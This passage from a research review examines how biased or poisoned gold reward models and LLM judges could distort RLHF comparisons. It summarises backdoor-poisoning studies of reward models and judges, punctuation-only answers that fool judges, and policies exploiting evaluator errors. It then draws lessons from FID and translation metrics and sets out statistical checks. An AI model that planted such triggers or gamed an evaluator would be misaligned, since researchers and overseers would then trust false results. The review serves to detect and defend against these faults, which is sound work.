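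These figures probably overstate what an attacker could do to other people's research. Tong and colleagues controlled both the evaluator and the candidate, so the trigger appeared in every answer. An independent group would not insert the trigger, so the attacker would have to rely on a feature that the group's method already produces. The experiment also compared finished models, using a language model that writes out its verdict as the grader. No study cited here has poisoned a public checkpoint such as ArmoRM and then rerun a published comparison of training methods.

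Some evaluators have weaknesses of this kind that nobody planted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested LLM judges on answers with no content. GPT-4o marked punctuation-only answers as correct up to 35 per cent of the time, and some large open models accepted a short opening phrase 60 to 90 per cent of the time. Someone who wanted to inflate a result could look for such a weakness in a popular scorer instead of poisoning one.

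### Defences measured by a reward model

Research on poisoning also relies on gold models. Rando and Tramèr measured the harmfulness of their policies with a 7B reward model that they had trained on clean data. They removed the secret word from the prompts before scoring. Removing it would also have disabled any backdoor in the reward model triggered by that word, but not one triggered by the wording of the answers.

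*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used a public checkpoint and trained 22 language models on poisoned preference data, mostly with DPO. In one attack, 3 per cent of the data trained the policy to mention a brand or a political subject when the prompt ended with a certain sentence. The study measured success by counting mentions, so that result doesn't depend on a reward model. Success ranged from under 1 to 81 on a scale of 100, and larger models were not consistently safer.

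In the other attack, poisoning 5 per cent of the data made answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, when the trigger was present. Fu and colleagues measured the damage by the drop in ArmoRM's rating for that quality. The helpfulness rating fell by 21 to 58 points and the honesty rating by no more than 12. They conclude that honesty is harder to damage, but the same figures could arise if ArmoRM's honesty rating varies less between good and bad answers.

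They also compared five preference-learning algorithms on a Llama 2 7B policy. The attack lowered the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores by 30.0 points under DPO and by 22.7 under IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting. Under the other three, the drop was between 27.6 and 28.6 points. IPO therefore looks the most resistant, although without the trigger its scores differed most from those of a policy trained on clean data. This ranking depends on how ArmoRM rates damaged answers. If it overrated the kind that IPO policies write, IPO would look safer than it is. There is no sign that ArmoRM is poisoned.

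Even a sound measure can lead researchers to choose the wrong defence if it measures the wrong thing. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) compared methods for finding poisoned labels in a classifier's training data. Researchers usually rank these methods by how well they retrieve the poisoned examples. In two of the four cases tested, choosing by that ranking would have left the attack success rate after retraining more than twice as high as another method did.

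### Why accuracy benchmarks can miss a rare trigger

A benchmark such as RewardBench reports accuracy averaged over ordinary pairs of answers. Suppose it has 3,000 pairs, three of which contain the trigger. If the poisoned model gets all three wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. That is smaller than the standard error, which is almost 0.5 points for a model with 93 per cent accuracy. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, gives the same reason why benchmarks fail to reveal them.

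Poisoning sometimes lowers ordinary accuracy too, but the drop may not stand out. In the *BadJudge* experiments, the evaluators' agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell by an average of 2.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.8. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compared a deliberately poisoned 7B model with two Skywork-Reward-V2 models and Beaver-7B. On RewardBench 2 the poisoned model scored 41.8 per cent, far below the Skywork models' 87.0 and 83.0 but well above Beaver's 27.8, so a low score doesn't identify a poisoned model.

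The model's ordinary internal activations didn't reliably reveal the trigger either. A classifier that used them to tell triggered pairs from normal ones was right only 54 per cent of the time on the Anthropic data, but 89 per cent of the time on factual questions, so how easily a trigger can be detected depends on the task.

A high rank can help a poisoned model spread, since researchers often choose gold models from leaderboards. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) studies this by calculating where a model would rank before and after poisoning. Wu and colleagues designed poisoned data that raised benchmark scores, to give developers a reason to use it. Scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and attack. They tested language models rather than reward models, and did not test whether developers would use the data.

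The attacker faces a trade-off, because a trigger that rarely appears on a benchmark may also rarely appear in an experiment. Optimization can make a rare feature more common, but only if the bonus for it is large enough. If a feature occurs once in 1,000 answers, about a dozen of 12,500 samples will contain it. The best of a dozen normally distributed scores is about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 12,500 is about 3.9 above. A bonus of 0.5 standard deviations would seldom give one of the dozen the highest score. The feature would need a bonus of more than 2 standard deviations, and anyone who saw a triggered answer's score would be more likely to notice a bonus that large.

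### Who would gain, and how likely it is

Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that a marketing team might want language models to praise its products and criticize a competitor's. A model developer could want its model to rank higher in automatic evaluations. Someone could also want a weak safety method to look effective so that others adopt it. Only the last of these goals requires the attacker to target research findings.

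*AI Integrity* (2026) notes that some post-training data is public, so outsiders can poison it, and warns that attackers could also replace a legitimate model's weights with a poisoned copy. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, used poisoned preference pairs that looked harmless and argues that common data filters would not remove them. If a gold model's developers have not released its training data, outsiders cannot search it for planted pairs.

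Targeting one published conclusion is much harder, because the attacker usually has to act before the experiment exists. The attacker would need to guess which methods researchers will compare, which feature will differ between them and which checkpoint they will choose. Published studies use several different gold models, so one poisoned checkpoint would affect only some of them. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) found that each LLM judge had different weaknesses, and that attacks fitted to one judge did not readily transfer to another. Poisoned preference data could affect more studies than a single poisoned checkpoint, because many highly ranked reward models share much of their data.

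A dishonest researcher also has easier options. When the ranking of two methods depends on the judge, as it did in the experiments by Oh and colleagues, the researcher could report only the judge that gave the wanted result.

Accidental bias is therefore a much more likely cause of a wrong finding than a backdoor planted for that purpose. More plausibly, poisoning could affect findings as a side effect, if someone poisoned public preference data to promote a product or a political view and a reward model trained on that data later became a gold model. Most comparisons of training methods would still come out the same, because the policies trained with each method would mention the product about equally often. The exceptions would be studies in which one method optimizes much harder than another, or changes which subjects the policy brings up.

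*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) studies attacks on scientific conclusions. In about 450 runs, it tested whether poisoned datasets affected the statistics or conclusions of research by AI systems. It counted an attack as fully successful only if the system neither detected the problem nor added a caveat. Nobody appears to have run a similar test with a poisoned reward model.

No published study is known to have used a secretly poisoned reward model as its gold model. Rando and Tramèr released poisoned reward models, but openly and for research. Attackers have used public model repositories for other purposes. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites malicious files found there that run code when a user loads them. The scanners introduced in response look for such code and don't examine how a model behaves, so a poisoned reward model would pass them. The lack of known cases is therefore only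 weak evidence that none exist.

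## What happened in other fields that relied on one learned metric

Nobody has measured how far a faulty gold reward model has distorted RLHF research as a whole. Researchers in image generation and machine translation have checked their learned metrics against human judgements, after many groups had come to rely on those metrics.

### Image generation

There is no single correct picture with which to compare a generated one, so researchers compare large sets of real and generated images. The usual measure, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), dates from 2017 and depends on one public network, Inception-V3, which learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of a dataset called ImageNet. For each image, FID uses the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final classification. It treats the numbers from 50,000 real images and 50,000 generated ones as two normal distributions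 and measures the distance between them,

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) sets. Lower is better. With a single feature the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones 0.5 and 0.8, the distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The formula contains nothing about how an image looks to a person, so FID is only as good as the network's features.

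*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) showed that the parts of a generated portrait that affected FID most were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people, so the network used to compute FID classified portraits by things like bow ties and seat belts. A generator could therefore lower its FID by producing these in the right proportions.

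They then lowered FID without changing the generator, StyleGAN2, which had scored 5.30 on portraits. They generated 250,000 images, weighted them to minimize FID, and drew 50,000 according to those weights. FID fell to 1.78, but the selected images didn't look clearly better, and obvious flaws were about equally common among the images with the highest and lowest weights. On four other datasets, the same method lowered FID by 42 to 72 per cent.

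To check whether the images had really improved, they computed the same distance with the features of other networks.

| Network supplying the features | Trained to classify ImageNet? | Change in distance on portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | Yes | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | −37.0% |
| SwAV | No | −12.7% |
| CLIP | No | −4.3% |

A researcher who had used ResNet-50 as a second check would also have seen a large improvement. Kernel Inception Distance, which applies a different formula to the same Inception features, fell by 87.5 per cent.

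The flaw had already affected a comparison between StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN, a method that used an ImageNet classifier during training. Projected FastGAN could match StyleGAN2's FID on portraits, but Sauer and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2021, had also run a study in which people preferred StyleGAN2's portraits. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recomputed the Fréchet distance with CLIP features, StyleGAN2 scored better, consistent with the human preferences.

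A year later, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reported the largest human test, with 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 paid participants. They saw real images and images from 41 generators and said which were real. On the three high-resolution datasets, no common metric based on Inception features correlated strongly with how often people were fooled. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, but FID often ranked them below an older kind of generator, the GAN. FID also rewards variety, which the participants didn't judge, but a lack of variety didn't explain the diffusion models' low ranks. One GAN had a better FID than most diffusion models, although its variety was further from that of the training images.

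Replacing Inception-V3 with DINOv2, a newer network trained without category labels, removed most of the metric's disagreement with human judgements. The formula stayed the same, so the fault was in the learned part of the metric. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had suggested SwAV and CLIP as possible replacements, but Stein and colleagues found that SwAV and the small version of CLIP used in the earlier study both matched human judgements rather poorly. The earlier study had shown that those networks avoided one known flaw, but not that they agreed with people in general.

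FID had agreed reasonably well with human judgments in early tests. Researchers were reporting disagreements by 2020, about three years after FID was introduced. It took about five years to explain the problem and six to measure it on a large scale. The overturned conclusions were comparisons between different kinds of generator. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for spotting failed training runs, following one run's progress and comparing small changes to one model, though they base this partly on the experience of people who have trained many generators. The bias didn't stop researchers from adopting diffusion models, probably because anyone could judge the images by looking at them.

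*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that FID is still the standard metric. Real photographs held out from ImageNet's training set score 1.68 against the training photographs. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, which is better than the score for real photographs, although people can still easily tell the generated images from real ones. Yang and colleagues trained a generator directly on FID and reached 0.72. They propose measuring the distance with six networks, dividing each result by the distance for real photographs, and averaging the six ratios. Real photographs score 1 on this scale, and the paper's best result is 1.89.

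Training directly on FID also makes its weaknesses easier to exploit. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learned a single noise pattern that lowered a generator's FID from 3.31 to 2.56 when added to every image, although the noise was plainly visible.

### Machine translation

Older translation metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference. Neural metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are trained to predict human ratings. Once these metrics had proved useful for grading, developers also used them to build systems, by filtering training data or choosing among candidate translations. The results were then graded with the same metrics or closely related ones.

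The main method of choosing is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system draws n candidate translations and treats each in turn as if it were a reference for the others. It keeps the candidate with the highest average score,

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_i}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}u(y_i,y_j),$$

where $u$ is the metric. With 128 candidates this takes about 16,000 comparisons. A cheaper variant uses a metric that needs no reference and simply keeps the candidate with the best score. This is best-of-n, with a translation metric as the reward model.

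*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested both methods on translations by Gemini 1.0 Pro. The table compares MBR decoding using MetricX with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step. The scores are averages over 14 language pairs.

| Graded by | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX | Verdict on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
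| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 | Much better |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 | Better |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 | Better |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.9 | Slightly worse |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 76.6 | Slightly worse |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 | Worse |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 | Worse |

Error is 58 per cent lower when measured with MetricX, and results from two separately named neural metrics are consistent with this. Before this study, researchers often assumed that grading with a different metric from the one used for decoding was enough.

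Human raters generally saw no improvement over greedy decoding when translations were chosen by a single metric. They marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. In four combinations of metric and language pair, including MetricX on Chinese to English, the chosen translations were significantly worse. In one example, a seller says that an order hasn't been shipped yet and will go out in the afternoon, but MetricX chose a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Only one person rated each translation, so small differences in the human scores are uncertain.

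Human studies from 2022 and 2023 found that the method helped. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that it used to make clumsy translations more fluent, but that newer models are already fluent, so it now mostly adds the metric's mistakes. If so, the metric was reasonably reliable for the systems of its time and became unreliable as systems improved. A gold reward model validated on answers from older policies could go out of date in the same way.

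Choosing translations by their average rank across several metrics worked better. An ensemble that included neural metrics, BLEU and chrF significantly beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation and was the best system on five of the six language pairs. The proxy ensembles of Coste and colleagues were all trained on the same labels, whereas these metrics had different designs and could correct some of each other's errors.

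*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem metric interference. In English-to-Chinese translation, MBR decoding with COMET raised a 7B model's COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. In ordinary comparisons, people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90 per cent of the time when the gain is more than one point, but here the chrF score fell from 43.2 to 39.8. COMET and chrF moved in opposite directions for about a third of the sentences.

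Interference was milder when a metric only selected the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained four copies of a 2B Gemma model, each on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One set was random, and CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX each selected one of the others. The team then graded the four models with nine metrics. In 25 of 27 comparisons, the model trained on filtered data scored better than the one trained on random data. But each of the three filtering metrics gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection. The experiment therefore supports filtering but doesn't show which filter is best.

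The problem became public in 2024 at the annual competition of WMT, a machine translation conference. A system called Tower-v2, which used COMET for MBR decoding, ranked first on all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics. Human raters disagreed, and they put GPT-4 first on English to Chinese. The organizers had graded with MetricX and CometKiwi instead of the version of COMET that Tower-v2 had used, but this didn't prevent the error.

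Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated COMET scores. They trained a model to predict COMET's score from other metrics, using translations chosen without any metric, and then used the predicted score in place of the real one for Tower-v2. Over all comparisons involving Tower-v2, the correction barely changed agreement with human rankings, which was 0.8278 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. It helped slightly more among strong systems (0.685 against 0.678). Replacing COMET with MetricX or XCOMET gave 0.822 and 0.820, slightly below uncorrected COMET. A version of the correction built only from metrics that use a reference translation did better, with agreement of up to 0.866.

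Translation researchers caught this fault faster than image-generation researchers caught theirs. Pombal and colleagues report that Fernandes and colleagues warned in 2022 against grading MBR output with the metric used to produce it, and that human evidence against related metrics followed two years later. The claim that decoding with one neural metric reliably improves a modern system did not hold up, and neither did Tower-v2's clean sweep. The metrics remained useful, since their scores still correlated somewhat with human ratings. The WMT organizers now treat automatic rankings as provisional. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that the ranking may favour systems that use a metric to select their output, and say that the human ranking will replace it. WMT (2026) again promises human evaluation.

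### Reward models as metrics

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that a reward model is the same kind of object as a metric, which would make these cases directly relevant to gold reward models. Both score generated text in a way meant to match human judgement, and both can learn to reward superficial features. They differ mainly in use, since a metric grades finished systems and a reward model trains them. Researchers have used some models for both purposes. For example, they introduced BLEURT as a translation metric in 2020 and tested it as a reward model the following year.

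Papers on reward models and papers on evaluation metrics nevertheless rarely cite each other. In Gehrmann's analysis, fewer than 10 per cent of citations went from one field to the other. As a result, reward-model benchmarks can omit strong competitors. On the hard translation questions of a multilingual reward-model benchmark, CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, chose the better English-to-Chinese translation 86 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for GPT-4o. It did much worse on translations into English. For Chinese-to-English, it scored 59 per cent against GPT-4o's 77 per cent, so these results aren't evidence that metrics are better in general.

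Gehrmann opposes merging the fields. A model that supplies the training signal shouldn't also be used to measure success, because training against it will exploit its errors. A study that uses one gold model both to label the training data and to score the results breaks this rule by design.

### How far the comparison goes

The closest parallel to RLHF research is that checking one learned metric with a related model failed. Measurements with ResNet-50 partly reproduced an improvement that existed mostly in Inception's features, and XCOMET scores also favored the translations chosen with MetricX. Public reward models are at least as closely related to each other. The ten leading ones that Christian and colleagues studied came from five developers but used only two families of base model, Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

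The errors also follow a similar pattern. FID was least reliable for comparing different kinds of generator, and the translation metrics were least reliable for comparing systems that had used a metric with systems that hadn't. Comparisons between small variations on one system were more reliable. The reruns with a new gold model suggest the same pattern, although there are far fewer of them.

A gold reward model usually influences the policy only through a proxy, which is less direct than a metric's influence on MBR decoding. The filtering experiment is therefore a better guide to the likely damage than the decoding experiments. Its main finding held, but the ranking of the filters depended on the grader. The effect in RLHF studies could be larger, however, because a policy may train against a proxy for thousands of steps, while filtering happens only once.

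Unlike image generation, which depended on Inception-V3, RLHF research also doesn't depend on a single network. In studies of only how a proxy fails to imitate its target, the gold model doesn't have to match human judgment. FID and COMET did have to match it, because researchers used them to decide which images and translations were better.

Other differences make a faulty gold model harder to catch. Papers on image generation print sample images, and a reader can easily spot a distorted face. Few readers will go through hundreds of chatbot answers to see whether the winning method pads them. Translation researchers have tested their metrics against human ratings every year since 2007, and their competition still pays people to rank the systems. RLHF research appears to have no regular event at which people rank policies trained by competing methods. Human judgement is also a less definite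 standard in RLHF than in translation. Anyone who reads Chinese can confirm that the seller never said the item was out of stock, but people reasonably disagree about whether a longer answer is better.

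## How a study can detect or correct a faulty gold model

A researcher can test a gold model for much less than the cost of repeating the whole experiment with human raters. The table lists the main checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and the faults each can detect.

| Check | Accidental bias in one checkpoint | Bias that many checkpoints share | Poisoned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
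| Record the version and file hash | No, but others can retest it | No | Only if someone swapped the file |
| Read the answers and count their features | If the researcher looks for the right feature | If the researcher looks for the right feature | Sometimes, if the trigger is a visible word |
| Rescore with an unrelated model | Yes | No | Usually |
| Search for answers on which two models disagree | Yes | No | Perhaps |
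| Have people judge a few hundred answers | Yes | Yes | If the trigger is common in the answers |
| Use tasks with checkable answers | On those tasks | On those tasks | On those tasks |
| Repeat the experiment with unrelated gold models | Yes | No | Usually |

### Recording which model it was

A checkpoint's name doesn't always identify it. A reader of Liu and colleagues' paper, for example, has to follow a link to work out which version of Skywork AI's first 8B reward model they probably used. Authors can identify the checkpoint exactly by giving the repository revision and a hash of each weight file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if any byte changes.

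If an attacker replaces a checkpoint with a poisoned copy, the copy's hash won't match the one the developer published. Checking the hash won't detect poison that was already in the model when the developer released it, but if someone later finds a fault in the file, the hash lets other groups work out which papers used it.

A study should also record the prompt format, because it can change a reward model's measured bias considerably. LLM judges are even more sensitive to their prompts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the example verdicts shown to the judge. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. The experiment used one judge and one answering model, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

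### Reading the answers and counting their features

Reading 50 random answers from each final policy takes an afternoon. If a fault affects 10 per cent of the answers, the chance of missing it in all 50 is about 0.5 per cent. If it affects 1 per cent, the chance is about 60 per cent, so reading is a poor way to find rare faults. It would, however, easily have caught the empty answers that had a win rate above 70 per cent under Beaver.

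Useful figures to compute over all of each method's answers include the average length, the share with bold text or lists, the share of refusals and the most common opening lines. A list of words that one method uses much more often than another may also expose a planted trigger if the trigger is a word, but is less likely to expose one that depends on a topic or a turn of phrase.

For formatting, researchers can also strip the bold markers from every answer and score the answers again. If a lead of 0.20 falls to 0.05, most of it came from bold text. Length is harder to remove, but researchers can compare only answers of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did. Neither test shows that the gold model is wrong, because people may like the feature too, as they liked lists in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

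### A second scorer

Using different models as labeller and scorer takes almost no extra effort if the researcher plans it from the start. Adding a second scorer later also takes little time. Coste and colleagues needed about 0.2 seconds to generate and score one answer, so 5,000 answers would take about 17 minutes.

The second model should have a different base model and different preference data, but developers don't always disclose enough to confirm this. A direct test is to count how often two reward models make the same mistake on pairs of responses that people have judged. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, introduced the PPE benchmark, which has 16,038 such pairs. Two models that are each right on 75 per cent of pairs will both be wrong on about 6 per cent if their errors are independent, and on 25 per cent if they always err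 together. The measured rate will be somewhat inflated, because both models will usually be marked wrong on a pair where the human voter made an odd choice, but it is still useful for choosing the least related of several candidates.

Disagreement between two models can also guide a search for faults. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. If $r_1$ is the score from the model under test and $r_2$ the score from the other, the policy's reward is

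$$r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y)$$

as long as $r_1$ is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt. Otherwise the policy receives a lower reward. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, which favours answers that the second model considers bad over answers that both models like to different degrees.

The search succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and two Nemotron reward models. People and LLM judges decided whether the answers were really worse. The reward models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. Bukharin and colleagues also used one of the Nemotron models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold model in their synthetic experiments.

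They also measured how far two proxies, trained with different random seeds, disagreed about an answer, and compared this with the answer's gold score. For the answers found by the search, the correlation was −0.70, so strong disagreement usually meant a bad answer. For ordinary answers it was −0.05. Disagreement can therefore expose gross faults, but it is little help in telling which of two ordinary answers is better. A search of this kind might also find a planted trigger, but only if the policy produces it during training.

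### Correcting the score with a small human sample

Comparing models with each other can't reveal a bias they all share, but comparing them with a modest number of human judgements can. Without human raters, a study can't calculate the gold model's error, defined earlier as $b=g-h$. Once people have judged some of the answers, the researcher can estimate the average error and subtract it from the gold model's scores.

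Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. Let $g_i$ be method A's lead over method B on prompt $i$ according to the gold model, and $h_i$ the lead according to people, on the same scale. The gold model scores the answers to a large number of prompts, N, and people score the answers to a small random sample of n other prompts. The estimate of A's true lead is

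$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-g_j),$$

which is the average gold lead plus the average human-minus-gold difference. The 95 per cent interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{h-g}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_g}{N}}.$$

Suppose A leads by 0.20 under the gold model over 10,000 prompts. On 400 other prompts, A's lead in human ratings is on average 0.15 smaller than its lead under the gold model, with a standard error of 0.05. The corrected lead is 0.05, plus or minus 0.10 (two standard errors). Most of the reported lead was probably the gold model's error, and the evidence no longer supports the claim that A is better. If the human lead had been only 0.02 smaller, the corrected lead would have been 0.18, plus or minus 0.10, and the evidence would still have supported the claim.

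Almost all the uncertainty comes from the human sample. If the gold leads have a standard deviation of 1, including their sampling error raises the standard error only from 0.050 to 0.051. Scoring more prompts with the gold model would therefore barely narrow the interval, and halving it would take 1,600 human-labelled prompts instead of 400. 400 judgements cost $120 at the 30 cents per comparison that Dubois and colleagues paid.

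The method doesn't depend on the cause of the error. It would also detect the false lead of 0.175 in the earlier example of a planted preference, because that lead is 3.5 times the standard error here. A trigger that appears in only a few answers might not occur in the sample, but it would have little effect on the average.

Correcting the scores does not change the training, so if the gold model also labelled the preference pairs, a different method might have won with human labels. To correct a curve of gold scores, the researcher needs human judgements at several points along it, because the gold model's error may grow with optimization. Collecting 400 judgements at each of three points (the start, the peak gold score and the end) would cost $360.

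### Correcting a win rate

People usually choose the better answer instead of giving a score, so the natural quantity to correct is a win rate. The formula from the discussion of win rates can be turned around to give A's true win rate,

$$w=\frac{\text{reported win rate}+q_B-1}{q_A+q_B-1},$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of A's and B's true wins that the gold model gets right. In the earlier example these were 90 and 75 per cent, and the gold model reported a 56.2 per cent win rate for A. The formula gives (0.562 − 0.25)/0.65, or 48 per cent, which is the true figure.

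In practice the two rates also have to be estimated from human labels, and errors in them carry through to the result. Prediction-powered inference also works on win rates, with each $h$ and $g$ equal to 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. *PPI++* (2023) refines it by weighting the gold model's labels between 0 and 1, with the weight chosen from the data, so that a poor gold model has little effect on the estimate. The table compares the methods on the same example, with 400 human-labelled pairs and 10,000 others labelled only by the gold model.

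| How the researcher estimates A's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Count the 400 human votes and ignore the gold model | 2.5 points |
| Correct the gold win rate with estimated error rates | 3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 1.9 points |

Using the gold model's error rates to correct the result does worse here than ignoring the gold model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this correction. With the best weight, prediction-powered inference gives a 95 per cent interval of about 44 to 52 per cent. That rules out the reported 56 per cent but doesn't establish that people prefer B. Establishing that would take about 1,500 human labels.

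Lee and colleagues still favour the error-rate formula because it stays unbiased when the share of true wins differs between the labelled pairs and the rest, but it needs the judge's error rates to be the same in both. On votes from Chatbot Arena, their corrected intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should, but were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on these votes was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a plain count of the same number of human votes.

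### Where the human labels come from

Using the same gold-model error rates to correct every method's score can make a comparison less accurate. Fiedler tested this on the biology questions where two judges had wrongly ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen 2.5. The judges' accuracy differed so much between the two models that correcting with shared error rates widened the false gap from about 12 points to 33 under one judge and 22 under the other. Prediction-powered inference with labels for both models' answers got the order right but put Gemma's lead at 14 to 15 points, when the true lead was about 5. The human labels in a gold-model study should therefore cover answers from every method compared, generated by that study's own policies.

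The labelled prompts should also be a random sample, drawn before anyone looks at the scores. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger et al., 2026) found that every method it tested was biased when the missing labels were not missing at random. If people judge only the pairs on which two reward models disagree, a researcher will learn a lot about those pairs but can't put the result directly into the formula. The paper also found that confidence intervals became too narrow when the data used to train the predictor were reused to correct it. A study could easily reuse data this way if it corrected ArmoRM with prompts from UltraFeedback, which was part of ArmoRM's training data.

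*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels. In simulations covering nine statistical tests, the corrected tests controlled their false-positive rates, while tests on raw judge scores did not. But 15 labels are too few for most method comparisons. In the example with a gold lead of 0.20, they would give a standard error of 0.26.

A study that has no human data for its new policies can roughly correct the gold model's results by using similar policies that people judged in the past. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, tested this on 280,737 comparisons judged by both a person and a reward model that Arena had trained. They estimated win rates for 73 language models, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. When they treated the reward model's votes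 as human, the intervals contained the true win rate for only 19 per cent of the models. After they widened and shifted each interval according to the reward model's errors on the other models, the intervals contained the true win rate for all 73, with a median width of 6.7 points.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a reward model's judgments can't simply replace human votes, even when the reward model comes from the site that collects the votes. The repair assumes that the new model is like a random draw from the same population as the old ones. A policy trained hard against a proxy may not fit that assumption, because optimization can favour the answers that the gold model overrates.

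### How many human labels a gold model can save

According to *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025), the share of human labels saved equals the squared correlation between human and machine verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased correction of yes-or-no verdicts can save more, unless it chooses what to label more cleverly.

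Dorner and colleagues show that when a model is at least as good at a task as the judge is at judging it, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is at most one half. The judge can then save at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives. The rough reason is that a model that is right 90 per cent of the time fails on one answer in ten, so a judge with the same error rate makes as many mistakes as there are failures to find. In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the saving stayed below half except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible if judging is much easier than the task itself, or if there is plenty of data for training a specialized judge.

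A comparison of two training methods that perform about equally well doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because the win rate is near 50 per cent and a useful gold model agrees with people more often than that. The correlation still limits the saving in labels. If the gold model errs equally often in both directions and agrees with people on a share $a$ of pairs, the correlation is $2a-1$, and the saving is $(2a-1)^2$. Saving half of the labels would require 85 per cent agreement. The table applies this formula to the checkpoints' accuracy on PPE Preference.

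| Checkpoint | Agreement with people | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 62.2% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 64.2% | 8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 30% |

These figures are rough, since a study's own answers may be easier or harder to judge than PPE's, and using the size of the score difference could help a little. Still, a researcher who collects human labels to correct ArmoRM might as well count the human votes alone. In a test with real votes, *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o-mini to judge 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Adding these judgements to the human votes was equivalent to having 20 to 25 per cent more human votes, so the same precision would take about a fifth fewer.

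The correction is still needed when agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90 per cent agreement can overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is certain to be correct only when their true scores differ by more than 20 points, and few published methods differ by that much.

### Stronger designs

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. PPE includes 2,555 such prompts, each with 32 sampled answers. A researcher can also train policies on mathematics or coding problems. The program supplies $h$ for every answer, so the researcher can measure the gold model's error throughout the experiment. But such tasks are narrow, and no program can check tone. A gold model that recognizes correct solutions may still overrate padding in an answer about stress.

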